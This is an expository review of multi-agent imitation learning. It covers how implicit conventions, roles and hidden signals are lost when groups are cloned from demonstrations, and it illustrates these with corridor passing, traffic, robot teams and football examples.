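# Learning unstated coordination from multi-agent demonstrations, and the safety of deploying what is learned

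## What it means to learn coordination from demonstrations

Multi-agent imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains programs to act in groups by having them copy recordings of groups. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a footballer, a driver or a robot arm. Recordings are useful because people can often demonstrate good teamwork that they can't describe as rules or as a score to maximise. But the recordings don't show the rules by which team-mates or drivers fit their actions to one another, so a program that copies the group has to infer those rules or do without them.

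Two people meeting head-on in a corridor are a simple example of the problem. They can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, but they block each other if one steps right and the other left. If a ceiling camera records both stepping right, the footage shows their paths but not why they chose the same side. Everyone in the building may keep right, one person may have moved a moment earlier and the other adapted, or they may have been lucky. These explanations lead to different predictions about the next encounter, especially one with a visitor.

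A demonstration is a recording of what several agents observed and did while acting together. Two walkers passing each other show implicit coordination when they fit their actions to one another by a rule that the recording does not contain. Passing on the right and passing on the left are two modes, or distinct ways for a group to succeed at the same task. Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *MIMIC-D*, which presents a method for training robot teams, to point out that either mode works but a mixture of the two fails. A convention, such as "keep right", is a shared regularity that settles which workable mode a group uses.

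Philosophers have a stricter account of conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) distinguishes conventions, such as driving on the right, from mere regularities, such as eating and sleeping. *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) summarizes and disputes Lewis's analysis, in which preferences and expectations sustain a convention, and some other regularity could have taken its place. A convention doesn't require spoken agreement. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising to. Machine-learning researchers use a simpler definition. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), a convention is a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate, and two agents are compatible if they score well together. That definition allows some conventions to be much better than others.

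People in real corridors have such habits. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, tracked forty volunteers in a corridor 1.75 metres wide in a Bordeaux hospital. Volunteers slightly preferred the right when walking round a person standing still, and the preference was clearly stronger when both people were walking. Pedestrians in Japan prefer the left. The researchers' explanation is that passing goes more smoothly when both people favour the same side, so each newcomer gains by adopting the majority's habit. In Xiao, Gao and colleagues' *Go left or right?* (2019), around 70% of participants crossing a circle to the opposite point went right, and handedness, gender and height made no significant difference. A split like this is awkward for a learner because the data contain both left and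 right choices, with no label marking which walkers were following a habit.

Expectations alone can decide whether an encounter goes well. In *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, Siebinga (2024) simulated pairs of walkers, each with a plan and a belief about where the other would go, and ran 100 encounters per condition. With unbiased beliefs, 2 encounters ended in a collision. With the same planning rule, there were no collisions when both walkers expected the other to pass on the same side by convention, and 25 when their expectations clashed. The simulated walkers could not speak or wave each other through, so 25 is probably too high for real people, and Siebinga found no real footage of the phenomenon to check the model against.

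### States, policies and equilibria

The standard formal model is the Markov game. At each step the world is in a state *s*, here the positions and speeds of both walkers. All agents act at once, and their combined choice is the joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Each agent *i* then receives its own reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), a number that measures how well the step went for that agent. Agents need separate rewards because two walkers can both want to avoid a collision but disagree about who should slow down. The recordings usually don't include these rewards.

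Agents rarely observe the whole state. Each receives a local observation *o*ᵢ. For example, a walker sees the other person's shoulders turn but does not see where that person means to go. This is called partial observation, and it is normal in traffic and on a football pitch.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A joint policy does this for every combination of the agents' actions. In the corridor, a joint policy can put half its probability on "both right", half on "both left" and none on the two clashing pairs. A product policy is a joint policy in which each agent draws its action independently, given what it observes:

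π(*a* | *o*) = π₁(*a*₁ | *o*₁) × … × πₙ(*a*ₙ | *o*ₙ)

A product policy cannot reproduce that half-and-half pattern from identical-looking starting positions, because the agents draw their actions independently and sometimes clash, so something has to link their draws. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, imagine a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that picks the joint action and privately tells each agent its part. Without a mediator, the agents need a common cue, a convention, or enough time to react to each other.

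An equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. It is a Nash equilibrium if the joint policy is a product policy, and a correlated equilibrium if the agents follow a mediator's private recommendations. "Always right" and "always left" are both equilibria of the corridor, so a learner cannot infer which one a new group will be in just from the fact that the people in a recording had reached an equilibrium.

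One more quantity does a great deal of work in this field. The occupancy measure ρ(*s*, *a*) records how often a policy visits each state and takes each joint action there. Over a task of *H* steps, agent *i*'s expected total reward is

*J*ᵢ = *H* Σ ρ(*s*, *a*) *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*),

with the sum running over all states and joint actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn every agent the same amount, whatever the unrecorded rewards were. This is why so many methods try to match it. But Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that a perfect match pins a policy down only in the states that the experts visited. Elsewhere the policy may do anything, which costs nothing while everyone follows the pattern (a value gap of zero) and can cost a great deal once one agent departs from it (a large regret gap).

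### How small errors grow

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrated action from the observation. It treats each pair of observation and action in a recording as a separate example. But when the trained model acts, each action changes the next observation. If a cloned walker drifts ten centimetres too far left, it faces a view that the recordings may not contain. Its next action is then less reliable and takes it further off course, which is called compounding error.

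Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic worst case. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and the task lasts *T* steps. The probability that the first error falls on any given step is at most ε. If the policy then errs on every later step, it makes up to *T* mistakes. Summing over the *T* steps where the first error could fall gives an expected total of up to *T*²ε mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes, against 0.2 if errors stayed isolated. Their remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, have the expert give the right action for each state it reaches, add these answers to the data and retrain. This can't be done when the expert is unavailable to answer, as with the footballers in last season's tracking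 data.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that quadratic growth can be avoided in some cases. The policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the recorded action. If the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and the policy class can represent the expert, the expected loss of reward grows only linearly with the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward is held to a fixed range. This result does not cover groups that switch between modes, because their choices vary from one encounter to the next. For such randomising experts, the paper proves that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when reward accrues at every step. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) adds experimental evidence that a policy class unable to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of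 data. A product policy cannot represent people who coordinated through a cue missing from their recorded observations.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder still to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system damps disturbances and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to learned policies that are also smooth and simple. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample. These tasks are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with task length in a simulated walking robot with continuous controls. But cloning can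 still fail badly in practice. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) tested plain single-step cloning in closed loop, where the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, and it succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 robot manipulation tasks.

The problem is worse with several agents, because each must cope with the others' mistakes as well as its own. When one cloned walker drifts from the demonstrated behavior, the other meets a partner unlike any in its data and responds badly, which puts the first in an even less familiar situation. If eleven players each err independently on 1% of steps, at least one of them errs on about 10% of steps. Bergerault and colleagues give a bound on the resulting loss that is proportional to the number of agents and to the square of the task's effective length.

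In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) run all the policies together for a short stretch during training, so that each policy faces the situation that the others' imperfect predictions have produced. They correct every policy towards the recorded actions, then slowly lengthen the stretch. They do this slowly because after a long run the simulated players may be far from where the real ones stood, and the recorded action is no longer a sensible correction.

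### What a recording can leave out

Four different things may be missing from a demonstration, and a learner that gets one of them wrong does a particular kind of damage.

A role or subtask is one agent's part in the group's plan. Football tracking data record each player's location but not which player is the left defender, and as Le and colleagues point out, players swap roles mid-play, so a learner must infer the roles along with the policies. If it assigns roles wrongly, two agents can end up doing the same job while another job is left undone. For example, two defenders might close down one attacker and leave a second unmarked, or two rescue robots might search the same room and skip the next.

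A policy can also go wrong in choosing a mode, and Dong and colleagues describe two common failures. In mode-averaging, the policy blends distinct strategies, so one that averages stepping left and stepping right walks straight into the other person. In mode collapse, the policy reproduces only one strategy, which is harmless if all team members collapse to the same one and dangerous if they don't. Modes and roles can also overlap. In one of Dong and colleagues' test tasks, two agents swap places around an obstacle. Four of the six ways to do this send both agents round the same side with one giving way, so knowing the mode includes knowing who yields.

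Coordination also depends on incentives, meaning what each agent stood to gain. Tang and colleagues describe a routing app that recommends a long route to a busy driver. Past drivers may have accepted such routes because the alternatives were worse. If the learned app copies the recommendations without preserving that reason, the driver ignores its advice, and traffic ends up in states for which the app has no examples. This also harms the people who kept following the advice.

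A convention can be the hardest of the four to detect, because it may lie in what an action means. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own and exchange a limited number of hints. In 9,017 recorded plays from an online community that teaches its conventions, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicts. Part of the difference came from hints about one card that pointed to another, which a newcomer reading them literally would misunderstand. On the road, if one driver flashes the headlights to mean "you go" and another reads "I am coming through", both merely stopping is a mild outcome. If the score falls when partners are swapped, some convention was probably in use, but Fukushima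 and Puphal note that this test does not identify which one.

### Three uses for a learned group

How much each of these errors matters depends on what the learned policies are for.

An operator may run the whole learned team, as when two robot arms lift a basket around an obstacle together. Since all the members come from the same training, their conventions only need to be compatible with each other, not with anyone else's. The team can pass the obstacle on either side, as long as both arms choose the same one.

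Placing one learned agent among people is harder than deploying a fleet of learned agents, because the agent has to fit the people's existing habits. A delivery robot that always passes on the left may work well among robots like itself but get in the way of most pedestrians in Bordeaux.

Developers also use learned agents as simulated people to test other systems. Siebinga mentions driver models already used this way for robots, and Fukushima and Puphal describe the growing use of cloned human players because tests with real ones are expensive. A simulator has to reproduce how often people make each choice, as well as the mistakes they make. If 30% of real walkers go left and the simulated ones never do, a robot can pass every test without meeting a walker who goes left, which is the encounter most likely to end badly.

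Most of the research concerns team sports, robot teams and traffic. Sports provide large tracking datasets that don't label players' roles. Robot teams are the most common case in which all the learned policies are deployed together, but their demonstrations are hard to produce because someone must control every robot correctly at once. *R2BC* (2025) avoids this by having a demonstrator control one robot at a time, and it matched or beat behavior cloning from fully coordinated demonstrations in four simulated tasks. In traffic, a carmaker can train a single automated car to drive among people and then test it against imitated drivers. If the car and the imitated drivers share an error about how people yield, the test can miss it.

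## Checking what the recordings can teach

No training method can recover a coordination rule from recordings that hold no trace of it, so it pays to check the data before training. Five questions catch most problems:

- Did the agents act together? Pairing one walker's track from Monday with another's from Tuesday gives data with no coordination in them. Clocks matter too. If one camera runs half a second late, the walker who adapted can seem to have moved first.
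- Does each label stay with the same agent? Tracking software sometimes swaps two players' labels when they cross, and the learner then credits one player with the other's choices. (Players who swap jobs are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)
- Did the agents use a signal that nobody logged, such as a glance, a horn or a radio call?
- Do the recordings mix several teams, or several levels of skill?
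- Do they include mistakes and recoveries, or only smooth performances?

Whoever made the recordings can usually answer the first two. The other three take some measurement and a little theory.

### Measuring coordination

Suppose the corridor camera records many encounters, and the two walkers always choose the same side, right in half of the encounters and left in the other half. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one agent's action reveals about the other's:

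*I*(*A*₁; *A*₂) = Σ P(*a*₁, *a*₂) log₂ [ P(*a*₁, *a*₂) / (P(*a*₁) P(*a*₂)) ]

Each matching pair has probability ½, but would have probability ¼ if the walkers chose independently. Each of the two pairs therefore contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, and the total is one bit.

A product policy trained on these encounters can copy each walker's habits perfectly and still lose that bit. If each walker independently goes right with probability *p*, both go right with probability *p*² and both go left with probability (1 − *p*)². They match with probability

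*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is ½ when *p* = ½. A shared preference helps less than one might expect. If both walkers go right 70% of the time, like the participants who crossed the circle in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, they match 58% of the time.

The same reasoning covers larger teams. If *N* agents choose independently among *m* equally common modes, they all pick a particular mode with probability (1/*m*)ᴺ, so they agree on some mode with probability *m* × *m*⁻ᴺ = *m*⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾. Three robots with two modes agree a quarter of the time, and four robots with three modes agree one time in 27. Mutual information extends to teams as the total correlation, which is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint choice. When the demonstrators always choose the same mode, each agent's choice has log₂ *m* bits of entropy and so does the joint choice, so the total correlation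 is (*N* − 1) log₂ *m* bits. The chance that independent policies agree is 2 to the power of minus that number, so each bit of coordination they fail to copy halves the chance of agreement.

These measures are easy to misread, for three reasons. First, a convention that everyone always follows produces no mutual information. If every walker keeps right, knowing one walker's side doesn't help predict the other's, and a product policy can copy the pattern. Second, two drivers who both stop at a red light are reacting to the light, not to each other, so the calculation should compare only moments that look alike to the agents. If one walker moves first and the other sees it, the second walker's observation already contains the cue. The only dependence a product policy cannot reproduce is the dependence that remains after accounting for the observations. Third, small samples make mutual information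 look larger than it is. A simple remedy is to pair each agent with a partner from a different but similar encounter, repeat the calculation, and check whether the real pairs score clearly higher.

*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) includes three small datasets that are useful for checking the arithmetic. The paper is about offline reinforcement learning, which trains from fixed recordings, as imitation does, but uses recordings that include rewards. In the datasets, two agents each go left or right and score 1 if they match. If they choose independently and go left with different probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula for their expected score becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

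| Dataset | Agent 1 goes right | Agent 2 goes right | Predicted match rate | Average score in the data | Score of cloned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.55 |
| Unfavourable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.00 |

The predictions are within 0.002 of the scores, so the recorded agents were choosing independently, and their mutual information was close to zero in all three datasets. The 62% agreement in the favourable dataset, which could be mistaken for teamwork, arose because each agent separately tended to choose right.

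The cloned agents' scores are more extreme than the data because the test had each agent take its most likely action every time. When trained on the favourable dataset, both agents always go right. When trained on the unfavourable one, agent 1 always goes left and agent 2 always goes right, so they never meet. With the neutral dataset, the outcome depends on random variation in training.

Separate agents can fail to coordinate even when they learn the rewards in these recordings perfectly. A joint value function gives the expected reward of each combination of actions, and here it is easy to learn: 1 for either matching pair and 0 for either clash. But each agent chooses only its own action. For agent 1, the expected reward for going right equals the probability that agent 2 goes right. In the neutral dataset that is ½ for both directions, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer either. In the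 unfavourable dataset agent 1 does better by switching to the right and agent 2 by switching to the left, but if both switch at once they still clash. A single controller that chose both actions scored 1 on all three datasets. Separate agents need some further way to agree, such as practising together in a simulator learned from the data. Barde and colleagues also reached 1 on all three datasets this way.

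### Signals that nobody logged

If mutual information remains after accounting for everything in the recording, the agents may have shared a signal that the recording lacks. Some signals can't be reconstructed afterwards. *Learning Translations* (2024), which trains a newcomer to join a community of communicating agents, treats the communication protocol as the only part of the community's strategy that the newcomer must learn from its data. The symbols have no meaning of their own, so any reshuffling of their meanings would have worked equally well. *CoLA* (2026), a method for coordinating robots that handle objects together, states the general limit that a learner can copy an all-seeing expert only to the extent that the learner gets the necessary information from its own observations or its partners' messages.

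*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which drones record the speeds and positions of cars on a motorway from above but can't see the tail lights that drivers react to. In a toy version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver uses the light to choose the right action every time and earns an average reward of 1. To an observer who can't see the light, the driver's actions look like coin flips. A clone that matches this random pattern perfectly earns an average of 0.5.

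At least that clone's failure is easy to understand. A subtler one arises when the recording contains a consequence of the missing signal, because the learner may treat the consequence as the cause of the driver's action. Zhang and colleagues work through a case with a second car in the next lane, whose braking the drone can see. It goes as follows:

1. The tail light is on with probability 0.618, and the weather is bad with the same probability, independently.
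2. The driver's action is 1 when the light is on and 0 otherwise.
3. The neighbour brakes only when the light is on and the weather is bad.
4. The reward is 1 if the driver's action is 1 in good weather or 0 in bad weather, and 0 otherwise.

The driver's action doesn't depend on the weather, so the driver earns 2 × 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.472 on average. A clone that ignores the neighbour and chooses 1 with probability 0.618 earns the same.

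A second clone also uses the neighbour's braking. Whenever the neighbour brakes, the light must have been on, so the driver's recorded action is always 1. When the neighbour doesn't brake, the action is 1 only 38.2% of the time. The second clone learns both facts correctly and predicts the driver better than the first, so an ordinary accuracy test on held-out recordings would select it. But the neighbour brakes only in bad weather, so this clone chooses 1 in the very conditions where 1 earns no reward. Its average reward falls to 0.292, lower than the first clone's.

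A second version used real speeds from the highD motorway dataset, but the light, the weather and the reward were still invented. The clone that ignored the neighbour reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with an error of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for the clone that used everything available. An automated search chose the original rules to make the damage as large as possible, so this shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

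*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) provides some evidence from a less contrived setting. It added a tile to a small simulated traffic grid that turned yellow whenever the vehicle in front had stopped, like a brake light. Agents trained on data with this redundant cue did worse than agents trained without it. Choosing training examples by how uncertain or mistaken the agent was about them, instead of at random, removed most of the difference. Both studies train one driver and treat the other cars as part of the environment, so they don't show how the error spreads when every car is a clone. However, a group in which each clone treats the others' braking as a cause seems likely to do worse.

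Zhang and colleagues give developers a proven test of which recorded variables are safe to use. It starts from a diagram of what influences what. Cloning the action from a chosen set of variables is guaranteed to match the expert's reward if, once those variables are known, no common cause still links the action to the reward. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, but adding the recorded frequencies sometimes can. In one family of such diagrams, about half of 100,000 randomly generated cases still allowed exact imitation. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to tasks with several decisions in a row.

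Drawing the diagram is the hard part. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates two kinds of hidden cause. The expert knew about some and responded to them, such as a flash of headlights, and the demonstrators can be asked about those. Others were hidden from the expert too and left misleading correlations in the data, so interviews won't reveal them.

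### Mixed teams and mixed skill

Real demonstrations usually contain several modes of team behaviour, as *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) points out, but most multi-agent methods assume that a single joint policy produced them all. Data from ten excellent teams can therefore be harder to learn from than data from one.

Barde and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-joint robot arm, with a separate agent controlling each joint. Some trained teams bent the arm clockwise and others counter-clockwise, and the dataset contained equal numbers of both. On a scale where 1 is the experts' average, separately cloned agents scored 1.02 when each could see the whole arm and the target, but 0.76 when each saw only its own joint and the target. An agent that sees the whole arm can probably tell from the arm's current bend which team's habit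 to follow. Some of the drop must come from seeing less, but the pattern suggests that mixing teams is most harmful where agents can't see which habit is in use. Keeping a team name and date with every recording takes almost no effort and lets a developer check whether each team is consistent on its own.

Mixed skill is an easier problem. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) shuffled 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings of battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent commands one unit, and discarded the labels showing which were expert. Their method begins by sorting the recordings. A language model, GPT-4o, compares 2,000 pairs and picks the better recording in each, using facts such as the units' health and positions. Some of its choices are wrong, so a second model fits a reward function to all of them together. The method then ranks the recordings by total reward and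 uses the top ones as the expert set.

The second stage is a weighted form of behavioural cloning. For each joint step in the data, the method estimates how much more often a good team would visit it than the full dataset does:

*w*(*s*, *a*) = ρ_target(*s*, *a*) / ρ_data(*s*, *a*)

Each agent then maximises Σ *w*(*s*, *a*) log πᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ). The weight depends on the whole team's action, so an agent gives little weight to its own sensible move if the team's action was bad.

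The method had the best or joint best average score on all 19 maps. On a ten-against-ten map with Zerg units it scored 10.2, against 7.3 for cloning all the recordings and 7.4 for cloning only the selected expert set. Results tended to peak when the expert set held about 200 recordings, which is the true number of expert recordings in the data, but someone with real recordings wouldn't know that number. The language model was also little use for simulated robot bodies because it couldn't interpret their joint angles, so those experiments used a rule that had access to the scores.

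However, sorting by quality doesn't narrow the data to one mode. Suppose that half of the 200 experts pass on the right and half on the left. All 200 deserve a high rank, so the expert set keeps both habits and the cloned pair still clashes half the time. Bui and colleagues prove that training the agents separately gives the same result as training them jointly, but their proof assumes a product policy from the start.

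Ranking whole recordings also risks placing a team that gets into trouble and recovers below a team that never got into trouble, even though the recovery may be the most useful thing in the dataset.

### Teams taught one member at a time

Skilled teams rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few recoveries. *R2BC*, in which a demonstrator controls one robot at a time, produces more recoveries. During each episode, the other robots run the policies they have learned so far, and only the controlled robot's observations and actions are added to its training data. Control then passes to the next robot, and at regular intervals every robot retrains on its own data. Early on, the partly trained robots make mistakes, so the demonstrator has to show how to avoid a collision or correct a badly aimed push.

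In the four simulated tasks, two or three robots must reach separate goals without colliding, lift a package balanced on a beam, steer a linked mass down a narrow passage, or push a heavy package. *R2BC* matched or beat its main baseline, which clones a single joint policy from a trained expert program that controls all the robots almost perfectly. It also performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which have access to the same expert. DART adds noise to the expert's controls so that the recordings include corrections.

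Part of the advantage comes from training a separate network for each robot, which clearly beat the single joint network on two of the tasks when both used the same joint demonstrations. A different comparison provides the evidence that live team-mates matter. When the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations, the results became unreliable and varied widely between tasks.

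The researchers also gave 240 demonstrations of each kind for two tasks with three physical robots. In the block-pushing task, *R2BC* moved the block 5.9 times as far towards the goal as the joint policy (*p* = 0.013). In the navigation task, it scored 3.25 times as high, but the difference over five starting positions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). It became significant when a supervisor could step in for three seconds to free a stuck robot. For the joint demonstrations, one person had to steer all three robots with two game controllers, sometimes laying them flat on a table. The results therefore reflect how hard joint demonstrations are to give as well as how well each method learns.

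Cloning alone rarely makes the robots better than their teacher. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) describes IBMARL, a method that starts with a team trained by *R2BC* and improves it by reinforcement learning. At each step, every robot has two candidate actions, one from its frozen imitation policy and one from a new policy in training, so a team of *N* robots has 2ᴺ combinations. Value functions score each combination using information about the whole team, and the team usually carries out one of the highest-scoring combinations. A penalty pulls each new policy towards the imitation policy, but only in states where the value functions still score the imitated action higher. After training, each robot runs its new policy alone.

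The experiments used the same four kinds of task, mostly with sparse rewards. Of the three baselines, one used no demonstrations, one replayed them during training, and one added a cloning penalty that faded on a fixed schedule. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Imitation policies | Demonstrator | Best baseline | IBMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −48.7 | −17.9 | −19.6 | −20.9 |
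| Narrow passage | −137.5 | −71.2 | −85.9 | −68.9 |
| Balance (success rate) | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.014 | 0.423 |
| Pushing a package | 15.7 | 37.2 | 0.35 | 21.3 |

On navigation, replaying the demonstrations did slightly better in the end, although IBMARL overtook the imitation policies sooner, after 47,000 steps instead of 122,000. In the last two rows, the baselines had the same demonstrations and reward but learned almost nothing, because a team that can't already lift together drops the package within a few steps and never gets a reward. IBMARL kept the imitation policies acting during training, so it continued to have successes to learn from. When a real person gave the demonstrations for the narrow passage, only 13 of the 24 episodes reached the goal, but IBMARL still scored −87.7, against −109.4 for the best baseline and −143.4 for the imitation policies. The only demonstrator in that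 test was one of the researchers, and all the results come from simulation.

Neither method has a recording of a skilled team to copy. In *R2BC*, the coordination comes from the demonstrator, who watches the team-mates and fits each robot's actions to theirs. One person teaches every robot, so that person's habits can serve as the team's convention. IBMARL also uses a known team reward that favours combinations of actions that work together. Both sources of coordination make the data harder to check. Most of the actions in an *R2BC* log come from half-trained policies that no longer exist, so the mutual information between the robots in the log is weak evidence of how well the finished team coordinates. Measuring that requires running the finished policies together.

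## Inferring hidden roles and subtasks

A football recording can have synchronized timestamps and a correct label for every player without showing which role each player was filling. In the usual formulation of this problem, due to Le and colleagues, a demonstration is an unordered set of *K* trajectories, one per player, together with a context, which in football is the ball and the opposing team. The learner must put the trajectories in a consistent order and train *K* policies, one for each place in the order.

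The order of the players matters because a policy takes in their positions as one list of numbers. It can only learn what left defenders do if the left defender always has the same place in that list. Sorting players by name would keep the list consistent within one team, but other teams have different players, and a single player provides little data. If each role has its own policy, the left defender's policy can learn from every left defender in the league.

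Learning how players behave in a role requires knowing who held it, but the main evidence of who held it is how well each player's movements fit the role. Le and colleagues therefore alternate between inferring who held each role and learning how players in that role behave.

### Alternating between roles and policies

The algorithm starts with rough policies and a rough model of the roles, then repeats four steps:

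1. Match each trajectory to one role, using the current role model.
2. Train one policy per role on the trajectories matched to it.
3. Run all the policies together and replace the recorded trajectories with the ones they produce.
4. Refit the role model to these new trajectories.

The procedure stops when results on held-out recordings no longer improve. Because of step 3, the role model learns from imitated movements. If an early matching blends two jobs into one role, the policies learn the blend, and the role model is then trained on movements that contain it. In football the policies ran for at most ten frames, or one second, at a time, so the imitated movements probably stayed close to the real ones.

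The role model is a hidden Markov model, which treats a player's movements as the visible output of a chain of hidden roles. It has a starting probability *p*₀ for each role, a probability *P*(*i*, *j*) that a player in role *i* will be in role *j* at the next step, and a distribution over what players in each role do. A role sequence *z* and a trajectory *x* of *T* steps together have probability

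*p*(*z*, *x*) = *p*₀(*z*₁) *p*(*x*₁ | *z*₁) × ∏ *P*(*z*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ) *p*(*x*ₜ | *z*ₜ),

with the product running from step 2 to step *T*. The average football sequence in the data has 176 steps, so ten roles allow 10¹⁷⁶ possible role sequences for each player. The forward–backward algorithm avoids listing them by passing running totals along the chain in both directions, which takes on the order of *K*²*T* = 17,600 operations. The backward pass lets later evidence settle earlier doubts. For example, a midfielder who drops back may be covering for a defender or just passing through, and the next few seconds usually show which.

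This model looks at each player separately, so it can put two players in the same role. The matching step prevents that. Suppose three defenders could each play left, centre or right, and a lower cost means that a player's movements fit the role better:

| Player | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If each player takes their lowest-cost role, A and B both go left, C goes to the centre and nobody covers the right. Matching instead assigns one player to each role and minimises the total cost. There are six possible assignments. Putting A on the left, B in the centre and C on the right costs 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and the other five cost 10, 10, 11, 12 and 14. C fits the centre better than the right, but sending A or B to the right would cost more overall. With ten players there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, and the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm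 finds the one with the lowest total cost without trying them all.

The lowest-cost matching can still be far from certain. If the costs are negative natural logarithms of likelihoods, and all six matchings were equally plausible beforehand, a matching with total cost *c* has probability proportional to *e*⁻ᶜ. The best matching has a probability of 52%, and the two with a total cost of 10 have 19% each. The algorithm trains the policies as if the best matching were correct, so in nearly half of such cases it would train the wrong policies on at least two defenders' movements.

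### The sign of the entropy term

Le and colleagues write the whole problem as a single objective. With *R* for the assignment of roles and *D* for the recordings, they look for the policies and the assignment that minimise

Σₖ E[ℓ(πₖ(*s*ₖ)) | *R*, *D*] − λ *H*(*R* | *D*).

The sum totals the imitation loss ℓ of each role's policy in the states that the policy reaches. The weight λ multiplies the entropy *H*(*R* | *D*), which measures how uncertain the role assignment remains given the recordings. For the three defenders, the entropy is 1.8 bits. It would be zero if one matching were certain and 2.6 bits if all six were equally likely.

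Since lower totals are better, subtracting the entropy rewards an uncertain assignment. Part of the paper agrees with that sign, because it describes the role step as maximising entropy. But the paper also calls the term a low-entropy penalty and says that the objective maximises the mutual information between roles and trajectories. That mutual information is

*I*(*R*; *D*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *D*),

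so if the overall mix of roles is fixed, maximising it means making *H*(*R* | *D*) small, which requires a plus sign in the objective. A plus sign also makes more sense, because a role model is useful to the extent that the recordings settle who held which role.

The slip probably did little harm to the experiments. The algorithm fits the hidden Markov model by a standard method that doesn't use the entropy term, which enters only through the matching costs. The published cost is *q* ln *q*, where *q* is the likelihood of a whole trajectory under a role. Multiplying probabilities over a long trajectory usually makes *q* tiny, and below about 0.37 a likelier role correctly gets a lower cost. Above that the order reverses, so a role with a likelihood of 0.4 (cost −0.37) would be preferred to one with a likelihood of 0.9 (cost −0.09). Anyone rebuilding the method can avoid the problem by using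 −ln *q*, which always falls as the likelihood rises.

### Predators and defenders

Le and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hunt and on professional football. In the hunt, four predators chase one prey on a grid whose edges wrap round, and can catch it only by surrounding it. Each expert predator always took the same side of the prey, but the learner didn't know which expert took which side. The baseline used the same training procedure but assigned roles arbitrarily in each game, so one policy might copy the left-hand predator in one game and the right-hand predator in the next.

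The policies trained with inferred roles failed to catch the prey within 50 steps in 8% of games, compared with 70% for the baseline and 2% for the experts. They took 22 steps on average, against 42 for the baseline and 18.3 for the experts. The true gap is wider, because the baseline played an easier game in which the prey had to move last. The baseline failed almost every time in the harder game, and the policies with inferred roles caught the prey every time in the easier one.

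The baseline was weak, though. The experts never swapped sides, so keeping their original numbers would have given the learner the correct roles. The experiment shows how much damage scrambled roles do, and that the method can recover the roles when they don't change. The learner also received the experts' corrections throughout, as in DAgger.

The football test had no fixed roles and no experts to consult. The data came from 45 games in a European league, divided into 7,500 sets of trajectories with about 1.3 million frames. Le and colleagues trained ten policies for the defending team, leaving out the goalkeeper, and measured the average distance in metres between the positions the policies produced and those of the real players. Inferring roles reduced this error substantially. Giving one central policy information about all the players reduced it little further, which suggests that consistent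 roles mattered more than central control. The error was highest for the policies whose players switched roles most often.

Distance from the real defender's position is a rough measure of how well a simulated defender plays, because a defender two metres away can leave an attacker free while one five metres away marks the attacker just as well as the real defender did. The attackers and the ball also followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated defenders did, so the test could not show whether a gap in the defence would have led to a goal. Le and colleagues had no score for the quality of the defending and relied partly on watching the simulated plays, which looked similar to the real ones. The inferred roles also resembled a common football formation.

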